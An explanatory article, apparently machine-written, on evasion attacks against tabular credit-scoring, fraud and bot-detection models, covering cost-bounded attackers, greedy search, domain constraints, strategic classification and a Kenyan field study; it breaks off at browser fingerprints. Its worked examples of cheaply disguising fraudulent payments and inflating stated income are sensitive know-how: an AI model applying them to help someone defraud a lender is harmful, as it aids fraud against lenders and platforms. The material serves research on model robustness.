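# Evasion attacks on credit-scoring and bot-detection models, and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

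## What are tabular models, and what is an evasion attack?

A tabular model is a machine-learning model that classifies the rows of a table. Each row describes one case, such as a loan application, a social-media account or a stretch of network traffic, and the columns contain both numbers and categories. Lenders use tabular models to estimate who will repay. Online platforms and network operators use them to detect automated accounts and hijacked computers. The model learns from past rows with known outcomes, then gives each new row a score.

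The person behind a row can often change some of its entries. In an evasion attack, somebody alters a row at decision time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The altered row is called an adversarial example. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in images, where a change too faint for the eye to see can flip the model's answer. Imperceptibility is a poor criterion for tables. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) ask whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", a question with no good answer. The relevant criteria for a table are which entries somebody can change and how much the changes cost.

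### Rows and decisions

Dana, an invented applicant, asks an online lender for $12,000 over 36 months to start a small business. Her row holds the loan's amount, term, purpose, yearly interest rate (14%) and monthly instalment ($410.13), her stated yearly income ($42,000), and the number of credit accounts she has ever held (21) and has open now (9), both from a credit bureau. Real rows are longer. According to a review cited in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), the usual columns cover demographics, financial history, employment and income, the loan itself and the wider economy.

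Dana typed in only some of this record. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FraudBench* that an applicant can influence self-reported fields but cannot freely edit credit-bureau records or the lender's internal risk scores. The columns also depend on one another. Amount, rate and term determine the instalment, so if Dana asks for $11,000 instead, the instalment has to drop to $375.95. Rules like this are called domain constraints, and a record that breaks one looks invalid before any model scores it.

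The model uses the row to estimate the probability of default, and the lender compares the estimate with a cut-off. Banks often automate this step for small retail loans, while for other loans the score supports a human decision, according to ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025).

Bot detection comes in two main forms. On a social network, each row describes an account, including its age, how often it tweets and replies, and how many likes and retweets its tweets attract. The TwitterBot dataset that Kireev and colleagues use has 19 such numeric columns and a label, bot or human. The other form uses network traffic to detect botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Here the classifier doesn't need the contents of the messages, because each row holds flow statistics, such as the total packets, bytes and connection time for each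 commonly used port (the numbered channels that keep a computer's services apart).

### How each type of model reaches a score

Logistic regression multiplies each column by a fixed weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Traditional credit scorecards often work this way, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Most EU banks still used regression analysis in spring 2024, alongside decision trees and neural networks, according to the European Banking Authority (the EBA's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence). Suppose Dana's lender computes

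*z* = 0.3 − 0.05 × income + 0.16 × amount + 0.3 × (1 for a small business, otherwise 0)

with money in thousands of dollars, and then the score *f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). For Dana, *z* = 0.3 − 2.1 + 1.92 + 0.3 = 0.42, which gives a score of 0.60. The lender turns down anything above 0.5, so it turns her down.

A random forest is made up of decision trees. Each tree sends a row through a series of tests (is the income below $43,000? is the purpose a small business?) until it reaches a leaf, whose value is the share of defaulters among the past loans that ended up there. Because single trees are erratic, a random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of them, each built from a different random sample of past loans, with a random choice of columns available at each test. If the leaves that Dana's row reaches average 0.58, that is her score. If a tree splits at $43,000, an extra $900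 of income that leaves her below that threshold makes no difference to its prediction, but another $200 that takes her above it may change the prediction completely.

Gradient-boosted trees are decision trees trained in sequence. Training starts from a base figure, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the base figure and the earlier trees combined, so its leaves hold corrections rather than shares of defaulters. If one past loan in five defaulted, the base figure is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. For Dana, the first tree might add 0.4, the second might add 0.25, and the fiftieth might subtract 0.02. If the total is 0.3 after several hundred trees, the same squeezing function gives a default probability of 0.57. XGBoost and LightGBM are well-known implementations. Boosted trees and random forests are both called tree ensembles.

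A deep tabular model is a neural network designed for tables. It turns categories into lists of numbers, then passes all the inputs through layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them. Its last step works much like logistic regression. Unlike a tree's score, its score generally changes gradually as a numeric input changes, so an attacker can use the slope to decide how to alter the input. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares five designs. TabNet processes a row in steps and chooses which columns to use at each step. TabTransformer represents each category using the row's other categories as context. RLN learns how strongly to penalise the network's weights, which leaves most of them near zero. STG uses random gates during training to find a useful subset of columns. VIME learns partly without labels, by filling in entries that were deliberately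 hidden.

With a tabular foundation model, the lender doesn't have to train anything, because the developers have already trained a large transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on many synthetic tables. The lender supplies past loans and their outcomes as context, adds Dana's row, and gets back a probability. The network's weights don't change. TabPFN and TabICL are the main examples in work on evasion. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) could give them at most 10,000 rows of context, so a lender with a million past loans would have to choose a sample.

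### Why tree ensembles remain common

Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all AI use cases that 118 financial firms reported for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Transformers came second with 10%. The survey covers all uses of AI in finance, from insurance to IT. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 13 European banks, which used mainly tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection. The banks that used neural networks did so mostly for fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks. Neither source covers social platforms.

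Lenders have little reason to switch from XGBoost to a deep model for the sake of accuracy. On Lending Club loans, Simonetto and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.723 for XGBoost and between 0.709 and 0.722 for the five deep models. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so guessing scores 0.5.) On botnet traffic, the deep model TabNet scored slightly higher than XGBoost, 0.996 to 0.994. Djilani and colleagues note that deep networks also tend to need far more computing power and data to reach the same accuracy.

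Alternatives to boosted trees do better in newer benchmarks. In *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark from 2025, deep learning catches up with boosted trees when it is given more computing time and several networks are combined, and foundation models excel on smaller datasets. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets. Open-source foundation models are competitive or best on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional neural networks still lead on larger tables, and on tables where the new rows come from customers or institutions absent from the training data. A big lender's loan book has well over 100,000 rows, so the case for trees is probably that they are cheap, familiar and about as good as anything else at that scale. The industry surveys date from 2024 and 2025, and foundation models may have become more widely used since.

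### The attack, stated formally

Write *x* for the original row and *h*(*x*) for the label the model gives it. Let *Φ*(*x*) be the set of feasible records: those the attacker could produce by changing only mutable features, the columns within the attacker's reach, and without breaking a domain constraint. Let *c*(*x*, *x′*) measure the change from *x* to *x′*, as a distance or as money, and let *ε* be the perturbation budget, the most the attacker may spend. The attacker looks for a record *x′* such that

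*x′* ∈ *Φ*(*x*),  *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*,  and  *h*(*x′*) ≠ *h*(*x*).

This is essentially the cost-bounded attack of Kireev and colleagues, who start from rows that the model classifies correctly, so we assume the lender is right that Dana would default. She can restate only her income and the loan's purpose. A new purpose costs one unit, each extra $1,000 of income costs one unit, and her budget is five. Changing the purpose to "debt consolidation" brings *z* down to 0.12 and the score to 0.53, which is still a rejection. Claiming an income of $45,000 as well brings *z* to −0.03 and the score to 0.49, so the lender approves a loan that it will lose money on. The changes use four of her five units, and the record breaks no rule.

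Evasion leaves the model unchanged, while poisoning alters the data it learns from. If Dana's accomplices took out hundreds of small-business loans and repaid every one, the next version of the scorecard would penalize small-business loans less, and she might pass without changing her application. A tabular foundation model's labelled context serves as its training data, so tampering with that context counts as poisoning even though no training takes place. Djilani and colleagues rule this out and let the attacker change only the row being classified.

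Honest improvement is harder to separate from evasion. Suppose Dana takes a weekend job, really does earn $45,000, and decides to consolidate her debts instead of opening a shop. She submits exactly the same *x′* and gets the same 0.49. The table doesn't show whether she has become more likely to repay. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) includes this distinction among its criteria as semantic preservation, which means that the change should not alter the real-world meaning of the case. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement because they consider any feasible change within budget a threat if it gets attackers what they want. That is sensible for guarding against fraud, but taken literally it would count the weekend job as an attack. The stricter reading fits ordinary usage better, since an evasion causes the model to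 make a mistake and approving Dana may now be correct.

Experiments on historical data cannot show which of the two has happened. A researcher who edits an old loan record knows whether the original borrower repaid, but nobody knows whether a borrower with the edited record would have. The researcher therefore keeps the old label and assumes that the edit would not have changed the outcome.

### Counting successes

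Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 past loans, of which 200 defaulted. The model flags 140 of the 200 defaulters and approves 490 of the 800 good borrowers. Clean accuracy, the share of unmanipulated rows that the model gets right, is 630 out of 1,000, or 63%. On the defaulters alone, it is 70%. These numbers are invented but realistic. In *Tabular Bench*, an undefended TabTransformer gets 63.3% overall and 69.9% on defaulters in the Lending Club data. A model that approved everybody would score 80% overall but catch no defaulters, which is one reason several robustness studies measure accuracy only on the class that the attacker wants to escape.

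Now suppose all 140 flagged defaulters, including Dana, attack the model within the same budget, and 98 get through. The attack success rate is 98/140, or 70%. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the same rows after the attack, so it depends on which rows are counted. The model still catches 42 of the 140 attacked rows, or 30%. Out of all 200 defaulters, that is 21%, because the 60 it missed from the start also count as errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only if every attack starts from a row the model originally got right. Djilani and colleagues use the larger denominator, which includes rows the model originally got wrong. The figures in *Tabular Bench* are consistent with that choice, since a model that withstands every attack there has a robust accuracy equal to its clean accuracy on the attacked class, which is below 100%. *Tabular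 Bench* counts an attack that produces an invalid record as a failed attack.

How Dana finds her *x′* depends on what she knows. In a white-box attack she has the model, so she can see that a new purpose lowers *z* by 0.3 and each extra $1,000 of income lowers it by 0.05, and work out the easiest combination of changes on paper.

In a black-box attack, she can only submit applications and see the results. If the lender's website shows the score, she sees it fall over five submissions, from 0.60 to 0.53, 0.52, 0.505 and finally 0.49. If it shows only the decision, she gets four identical rejections first and can't tell whether she is getting closer to approval. Limits on repeat applications would hurt her more in that case. In a grey-box attack, she has partial knowledge of the model. For example, she may know its type but not its weights.

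Dana could also use a transfer attack, which requires no contact with the lender until she applies. She trains her own model on public loan data, finds a record that fools it, and submits that record to the lender. Her model might give the new purpose and an income of $44,000 a score of 0.48, but the lender's scorecard gives the same record 0.505, so the attack fails. The transfer rate is the share of records that fool the lender's model among those that fooled hers. If 100 defaulters' records fool her model and 45 of them also fool the lender's, the transfer rate is 45%.

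### The datasets

Five public datasets recur in this field. IEEE-CIS concerns payment fraud and serves here only as a comparison.

| Dataset | One row is | Rows | Class balance | Label the attacker wants to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | a Lending Club loan | 1,220,092 | 80% repaid, 20% charged off | charged off |
| HomeCredit | a home-loan application | about 300,000 | near even as tested (inferred) | default |
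| TwitterBot | a Twitter account | over 3,400 | about 57% to 43% (inferred) | bot |
| CTU-13 | a summary of network traffic | 198,128 | 99.3% legitimate, 0.7% botnet | botnet |
| IEEE-CIS | an online payment | 590,540 | 96.5% legitimate, 3.5% fraud | fraud |

The LCLD and CTU-13 figures come from Simonetto and colleagues, and the IEEE-CIS figures from Zeng and colleagues. The class balance for HomeCredit and TwitterBot is inferred from the random-baseline accuracies that Kireev and colleagues report, 0.501 and 0.566 respectively. Their baseline for IEEE-CIS is 0.500, although only 3.5% of the raw payments are fraudulent, so they may well have balanced the classes before testing. Accuracies from their study should not be compared directly with figures from the raw data.

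In LCLD, "charged off" means that the lender gave up on collecting the debt. Simonetto and colleagues describe the dataset in their main text as accepted and rejected requests, but according to their appendix, Lending Club had approved every loan in it, and the label records whether the borrower repaid. A "rejection" in these experiments is therefore a prediction of default, and the people whom Lending Club turned away are not in the data. There is also more than one version of LCLD. The one in *FraudBench* has 1,340,968 rows and a different set of columns.

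Only about 400 of the roughly 55,000 rows in CTU-13's test portion are botnet rows, and every robustness figure for that class is calculated from them.

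## What can an attacker change, and at what cost?

Dana's budget was five arbitrary units. To apply the same definition to a real lender or platform, researchers have to decide what the units are and which columns an attacker can change. Image researchers measure changes as distances. Kireev and colleagues argue that money is the natural unit for tables.

### Why distance fits tables badly

An image attack usually has to satisfy ‖*x′* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*, where *x* is the original image and *x′* is the altered one, both written as lists of numbers. With *p* = 2, the left-hand side is the straight-line distance between the two lists. With *p* = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number. If *ε* is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two images.

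Kireev and colleagues imagine a fraud detector with only two inputs, the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. The detector flags a fraudster's $200 payment from an Android phone. Raising the amount to $201 might count as an imperceptible change, and raising it to $2,000 surely wouldn't. But the fraudster gains much more if the $2,000 payment gets through, so a definition of attacks that allows only imperceptible changes excludes the one the bank should fear most.

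The device column causes a different problem, because the distance between two values doesn't reflect what it costs to change one to the other. Software usually stores a category as a row of zeros and ones, so Android might be (1, 0) and iPhone (0, 1). The straight-line distance between any two values is then √2, or about 1.41, for device type and for any other category, such as the type of payment card. But Kireev and colleagues estimate that changing the device type costs a fraudster $0.10 and changing the card type costs $20.

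Some researchers have tried to adapt imperceptibility to tabular data. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) assume a loan expert checks important columns, such as income, more closely than the rest. They weight each column's change by the column's importance before measuring the distance, so a change in the number of pets counts for less than a change in salary. On four credit datasets, their attack made changes 1.7 times as large on average as those of DeepFool, a standard image attack, but put more of the change in columns with low weights. More recently, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) scored attacks by how many columns they alter and how far the new record is from the original.

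Ballet and colleagues are right that a human reviewer can stop an attack, but they base their weights on each column's correlation with the outcome rather than on reviewers' judgments. Their experiments also leave out unordered categories. Kireev and colleagues treat this approach as a special case of their own, in which important columns cost more to change. An attacker who fears detection can also subtract the expected loss from being caught, measured in dollars like the other costs.

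### Two attackers

The cost-bounded attacker defined earlier accepts any feasible record that changes the decision and satisfies *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*. The cost *c* can be in dollars and doesn't have to be a distance, so raising a value may cost more than lowering it. A category can also have its own set of costs. In the experiments, the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes.

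This attacker would spend the same amount to push through a $10 payment as a $10,000 one. The utility-bounded attacker is more businesslike. Write *g*(*x′*) for the gain from a successful attack. The attack utility is

*u*(*x*, *x′*) = *g*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*),

and the attacker goes ahead only if *h*(*x′*) ≠ *h*(*x*) and *u*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *τ*, where the margin *τ* is the smallest profit worth the trouble.

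Kireev and colleagues mostly assume that the changes leave the gain alone, so that *g*(*x′*) = *g*(*x*). Then

*g*(*x*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *τ*  is the same condition as  *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *g*(*x*) − *τ*.

The right-hand side depends only on the original record, so it works as a budget, *ε*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − *τ*. The utility-bounded attacker is therefore a cost-bounded attacker whose budget varies by record, and the same search can work for both.

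In their conference slides, Kireev and colleagues disguise a $267 payment by changing the card type ($20), the e-mail domain ($0.50) and the billing country ($14). The changes cost $34.50 and leave a profit of $232.50. The same changes to a $28 payment would lose $6.50. A cost-bounded attacker with $40 to spend per payment would make both attacks. A utility-bounded attacker with a margin of zero can spend up to the value of each payment, so would make only the first.

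Treating the gain as constant is a simplification, since a borrower who asks for a smaller loan to get past the model also receives less. Kireev and colleagues dropped this assumption for the IEEE-CIS payments by letting the attacker raise the amount, at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. Attacks on undefended models were about as successful and profitable as before, as expected, because the added cost cancelled the added gain.

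### Where the prices come from

For HomeCredit, a dataset of home-loan applications, Kireev and colleagues assume that an attacker can change 28 of the 33 columns they use. They sort these changes into six groups.

| Assumed cost | Columns | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | weekday and hour of the application, e-mail, contract type | negligible effort |
| $1 per extra $1 | income | chosen for illustration |
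| $10 | phone numbers | market price of a SIM card |
| $100 | car and property ownership, and various job and address columns | a temporary change on paper, such as transferring a car for the application period |
| $1,000 | education, family status, children | a forged document or a permanent change |
| $10,000 per step | scores from outside credit agencies | a model of sharing another person's good credit for a fee |

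In the credit-score model, each $10,000 spent halves the gap between the applicant's score and the maximum of 1. Moving from a score *x* to a score *x′* therefore costs $10,000 × log₂[(1 − *x*)/(1 − *x′*)]. For example, going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Kireev and colleagues say that this assumption isn't fully realistic, because nobody outside the credit agencies knows how they compute their scores.

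The TwitterBot costs are based on darknet market prices for Twitter accounts with different characteristics. Changing likes per tweet or retweets per tweet costs $0.025, and changing how much the account has tweeted or replied costs $2. These are the only four entries in the price list, although elsewhere the paper lists the account's age as something the attacker can buy.

All these figures are assumptions. A few are based on market prices, and the rest are round numbers chosen to make the experiments possible. The income figure is especially arbitrary. Typing a higher income into a form costs nothing, while supporting it with convincing evidence might cost a lot or be impossible, and there is no obvious reason for either cost to equal the amount by which the income is overstated.

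The gains are rough too. For HomeCredit, the gain is the whole loan, so the margins *τ* in the experiments run from $10,000 to $800,000, and most of the prices in the table are trivial by comparison. For TwitterBot, the gain is the account's number of followers, so subtracting a dollar cost from it implicitly values each follower at one dollar.

Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's prices, since a model that resists an attacker who pays $10 per phone number also resists one who pays $30. Overestimating prices is dangerous because the model may not resist an attacker who pays less. They name the need to estimate the attacker's aim, costs, budget and gains as the main limitation of their defences. A later section covers how much accuracy these defences lose.

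### The greedy search

Even with a complete price list, a cheap attack can be hard to find. If 28 columns could each take ten values, there would be 10²⁸ possible records. Kireev and colleagues treat the feasible records as points in a network and link two records if they differ in exactly one column. The link carries the price of that change. Columns with continuous values, such as income, get a grid of allowed values. Their attack then moves through the network one change at a time:

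1. List the feasible records that differ from the current record in one column.
2. Discard any whose total cost, counted from the original record, exceeds the budget.
3. Ask the model to score those that remain.
4. Divide each improvement in score by the price of the change.
5. Move to the record with the highest ratio. Stop if the model's decision has flipped, and otherwise start again from step 1.

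If *f* is the score for the class the attacker wants to escape, the ratio for a move from record *v* to record *t* is [*f*(*v*) − *f*(*t*)] / *c*(*v*, *t*). The attack is black-box but needs to see the model's scores, and it works on both trees and neural networks.

An invented detector scores the same $200 Android payment, and the fraudster can change three of its columns: device, e-mail domain and card type. These changes cost $0.10, $0.20 and $20 respectively, the prices that Kireev and colleagues assume for IEEE-CIS. The detector converts a total *z* into a fraud score as Dana's scorecard does, and flags any payment that scores above 0.5. The payment starts at *z* = 1.2, a score of 0.769. Changing the device lowers *z* by 0.2, changing the e-mail domain lowers it by 0.3, and changing the card type lowers it by 1.3.

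| Step | Possible change | Price | New score | Drop in score per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **device** | $0.10 | 0.731 | 0.375 |
| 1 | e-mail | $0.20 | 0.711 | 0.288 |
| 1 | card | $20 | 0.475 | 0.015 |
| 2 | **e-mail** | $0.20 | 0.668 | 0.314 |
| 2 | card | $20 | 0.426 | 0.015 |
| 3 | **card** | $20 | 0.354 | 0.016 |

The search picks the changes in bold, which cost $20.30 and get the payment through for a profit of $179.70. Changing only the card would have been enough and saved 30 cents. Greedy searches make this kind of mistake because they pick the best value at each step and never undo a change. With a budget of $10, the search would have stopped after the second step, with the payment still flagged.

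Kireev and colleagues compared the shortcut with an exhaustive method that always finds the cheapest successful attack. The shortcut's median attack cost the same as the cheapest one, and on average its attacks cost 1.8 times the minimum. Against the neural network TabNet, the average was only 1.03 times the minimum. A few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum.

Overheads that large are possible when changes work only in combination. Suppose changing only the device or only the e-mail domain has no effect on a different detector, but changing both gets the payment cleared. The two changes together cost $0.30. Because neither helps alone, the greedy search selects the $20 card instead. If the card works, the attacker pays about 67 times what the two changes would have cost.

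The overhead figures come from IEEE-CIS, where the attacker can change only three columns. In HomeCredit the attacker can change 28, so a greedy search could miss more combinations. But on IEEE-CIS, keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one didn't raise the success rate at a $10 budget. An evaluation with this attack could still underestimate what a patient attacker can do, because some records that look too expensive to disguise may have a cheap solution that the search misses.

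### What is out of reach

The price list leaves out two obstacles: domain constraints, and immutable columns, which the attacker can't change at any price. A bank's working system gives an idea of the proportions. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, studied the random forest that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, used to decide whether customers could overdraw their accounts. Each request had 46 columns, of which an attacker could change 16. The other 30 included values that the bank calculated from a customer's history over time. A risk grade assigned by the bank would be off limits in the same way. (The bank kept its real columns confidential, so the published examples are substitutes of similar complexity.)

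Standard attacks that ignored the rules produced no valid records on this system, although one flipped 75% of the decisions and another flipped 80%. An attack designed to follow the rules found valid records for 8.45% of the requests.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) sets out rules for what an attacker can change in public datasets. Its version of the Lending Club data has 19 immutable columns, which an attacker can't change, 94 limits on single columns and 10 relationships between columns, including the instalment formula. The botnet data has 324 immutable columns and 360 relationships. For example, a network packet can't be larger than 1,500 bytes, which limits the statistics that the classifier receives.

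Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when a record satisfies the rule. For a rule of the form *a* = *b*, the penalty is |*a* − *b*|, and for *a* ≤ *b* it is max(0, *a* − *b*). If Dana lowers her loan to $11,000, the instalment should be $375.95, so leaving it at $410.13 gives a penalty of 410.13 − 375.95 = 34.18. Her 9 open accounts add no penalty because they don't exceed her total of 21. An attack can then search for a record that the model misclassifies and whose penalties sum to zero.

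Some columns that the lender computes change with the applicant's answers, so they need more care. Suppose the lender divides Dana's monthly instalment by her monthly income. With an income of $42,000 a year the ratio is 11.7%, and with $45,000 it is 10.9%. She can't enter the ratio directly, but it changes whenever she changes her income. An attack that changes her income but holds the ratio fixed produces an inconsistent record, and one that sets the ratio freely gives her control she doesn't have. By contrast, nothing she writes on the form will alter a score based on years of repayments.

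Zeng and colleagues tested how an attack on a neural network performs when it can change only the columns an outsider could plausibly influence. On the IEEE-CIS payments, this restriction cut the number of valid successful attacks from about 94 to 4. On the Lending Club loans, the attack flipped roughly 2,830 predictions with or without the restriction, and the share of valid records rose from 73% to 100% with it. They say the results differ because the loan model relied on information borrowers state themselves, such as income, amount and purpose, while the payment model relied more on columns the institution controls.

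Their budget is still a distance, however, and they say it isn't an economic model. Each entry can move by at most 0.1 after rescaling. A switch from Visa to Mastercard moves two entries by 1, so the attack can never change a category, however cheap the change would be in reality. Kireev and colleagues do put a price on every change, but they avoid columns that depend on one another and treat the rest as independent. A realistic test would need both prices for the changes and rules for how the columns depend on one another.

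### Responding to a published rule

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related situation under the name of strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury moves first and publishes a rule *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. The Contestant, who knows the rule, may change a record *x* into Δ(*x*) at a cost. The payoffs are

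Jury: Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]  Contestant: E[*f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))],

where *h* now stands for the correct answer about the original person. Going from rejection to acceptance raises the Contestant's payoff by 2, from −1 to +1, so people change their records only if that costs less than 2. In the terms used above, they are utility-bounded attackers who all have a gain of 2 and a margin of zero.

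Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.1. A family will buy up to 19 books to get in, but not 20. The school can therefore set the threshold at 120. Families with more than 100 books will buy any they need to reach it, and everyone else will find it too expensive. The school gets the pupils it wanted, although families with 101 to 119 books have to buy more just to meet the threshold. Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold like this is close to the best possible rule for a broad class of costs. For costs in general, even finding a close approximation to the best rule is computationally intractable, unless P = NP.

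Gaming differs morally from an evasion attack. Hardt and colleagues define it as behaviour that is neither dishonest nor against the rules, and well-qualified people do it too. Hardt and colleagues also want decision rules that still work when everyone can read them. Lenders often keep their scoring methods secret to prevent gaming, but the methods can leak, and outsiders can learn a good deal about them from the lenders' decisions.

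*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) connects the two fields by showing that the usual adversary is a strategic opponent who gains from every mistake the model makes. Real opponents gain from only some mistakes. A borrower who would default wants the lender to approve the loan by mistake, but one who would repay wants a correct decision. A test that lets an attacker push good borrowers into rejection therefore includes changes that applicants have no reason to make.

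In both frameworks the cost of a change is usually fixed. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), the lender chooses part of it. A false entry costs the effort of faking it plus *p*Δ, where *p* is the chance of detection and Δ (here a number) is what the applicant loses if caught, including the approval. In the paper's example, approval is worth 1 and Δ is 2. An applicant can earn a credential for 0.6, fake an income for 0.3 or fake an asset figure for 0.2, and any one of these is enough for approval.

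If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the false asset figure costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 and the false income costs 0.4. Both cost less than the credential, so the applicant fakes the assets. At a detection rate of 40%, the two fakes cost 1.0 and 1.1, and the same applicant earns the credential instead. Faking the assets and earning the credential cost the same at a detection rate of 20%. The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the chance of being caught doesn't depend on the size of the lie. Still, it shows why a fixed cost for inflating one's income is hard to defend, since the cost depends on how often the lender checks.

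## Is feature manipulation seen in practice, and who bears the cost?

The prices in the last section were mostly assumptions. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured such prices in the field by paying people in Nairobi to change the behaviour that a scoring rule used.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyan lenders score applicants on how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan of this kind when Björkegren and colleagues ran their experiment. The researchers built an app that imitates the lenders' apps and installed it on the phones of 1,557 people. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls a person made each week. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid small rewards instead.

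In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. Later, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants it classified as, for example, high earners or intelligent.

Björkegren and colleagues estimated the costs of changing behaviours from the weeks in which they rewarded only one behaviour. They assume that changing a behaviour by *d* units costs ½*cd*², so each further unit costs more than the one before. Somebody who earns *β* cents per unit does best by choosing *d* = *β*/*c*, so a large response to a small reward implies a low *c*. The last column below shows the cost of 20 extra units a week under this formula.

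| Behaviour | Estimated *c* (cents per unit squared) | Cost of 20 more a week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | $0.07 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | $0.07 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | $0.96 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | $2.22 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | $3.86 |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | $12.08 |

The order makes sense because texts are cheaper than calls, and making a call is easier than getting somebody else to make one. The highest estimates are not meaningful as prices. In an online appendix to the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list 64 behaviours, and the estimate for average call length implies that the first extra second costs over $15,000. The estimation method pushes the cost towards infinity when responses are weak, so such a high figure shows only that participants hardly responded.

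The researchers then compared two ways of choosing a scoring rule. The ordinary rules came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. For the high-earner reward, the ordinary rule added 0.625 cents per call made and 0.065 cents per text received, and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. By the formula, a participant who knew the rule would send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. Participants who saw the rule sent 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls, but the standard errors (11.0 and 12.9) are large enough that either result could be due to chance.

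The lender could adjust if everybody sent 11 fewer texts, but some people change their behaviour more easily than others. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th, so a low text count could mean either a high income or skill at responding to incentives. The "strategy-robust" rules use estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change, and put less weight on the easier ones. For the high-earner reward, the robust rule cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents and gave no weight to texts received.

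Across all the rewards, payments under the ordinary rules were off by $3.78 (root mean square) when participants didn't know the rule. When the app showed them the rule, the error rose by 23% to $4.64. With the robust rules, also shown in full, it was $4.13. That improvement over the ordinary rules is statistically significant across all the rewards, but not for the high-earner reward alone. When participants could see the rule, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 38.5% when it was hidden.

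The experiment also avoids a problem with historical loan records, where nobody knows whether a borrower whose record has been edited would have repaid. Björkegren and colleagues had surveyed participants' incomes beforehand, and sending fewer texts doesn't raise a person's income, so a participant who looked richer in the phone data had made the rule's prediction less accurate.

The study doesn't show how many real borrowers manipulate their features. Participants were explicitly invited to do so and had an earnings calculator. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that they also had a discussion of how to change each behaviour. They had nothing to fear from being caught. The rules were also simple and weak. Each used at most three columns, and phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Manipulation might affect a lender's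 model less if it had better columns.

### Manipulation of real lenders

Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraud that looks very much like a black-box attack. A scam artist spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he had worked out the lender's algorithm, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The researchers also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people gave the hope of a larger loan as one of their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. Such saving may be gaming or the prudence that the lender wants to reward.

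The better measurements of false statements on forms come from welfare programmes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites an Indonesian study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for benefits, and the resulting manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. Loan applicants want to look richer instead, but they have the same opportunity to misreport when nobody checks their answers.

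Evidence of misstated income in online lending is weaker. Niewzwaag and colleagues argue that digital applications make distorted entries more likely, but they don't measure how often borrowers misstate their income. A lender's own records may not help much either. If the lender never verified the $45,000 income Dana reported, it has no true figure for comparison and can't distinguish her default from any other.

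### Bots that alter their fingerprints

Bots are easier to study because researchers can buy them. When a browser loads a page, the site can read details such as the device model, screen size, number of processor cores, installed plugins and time zone. These details make up a browser fingerprint, which anti-bot services use to distinguish people from bots.

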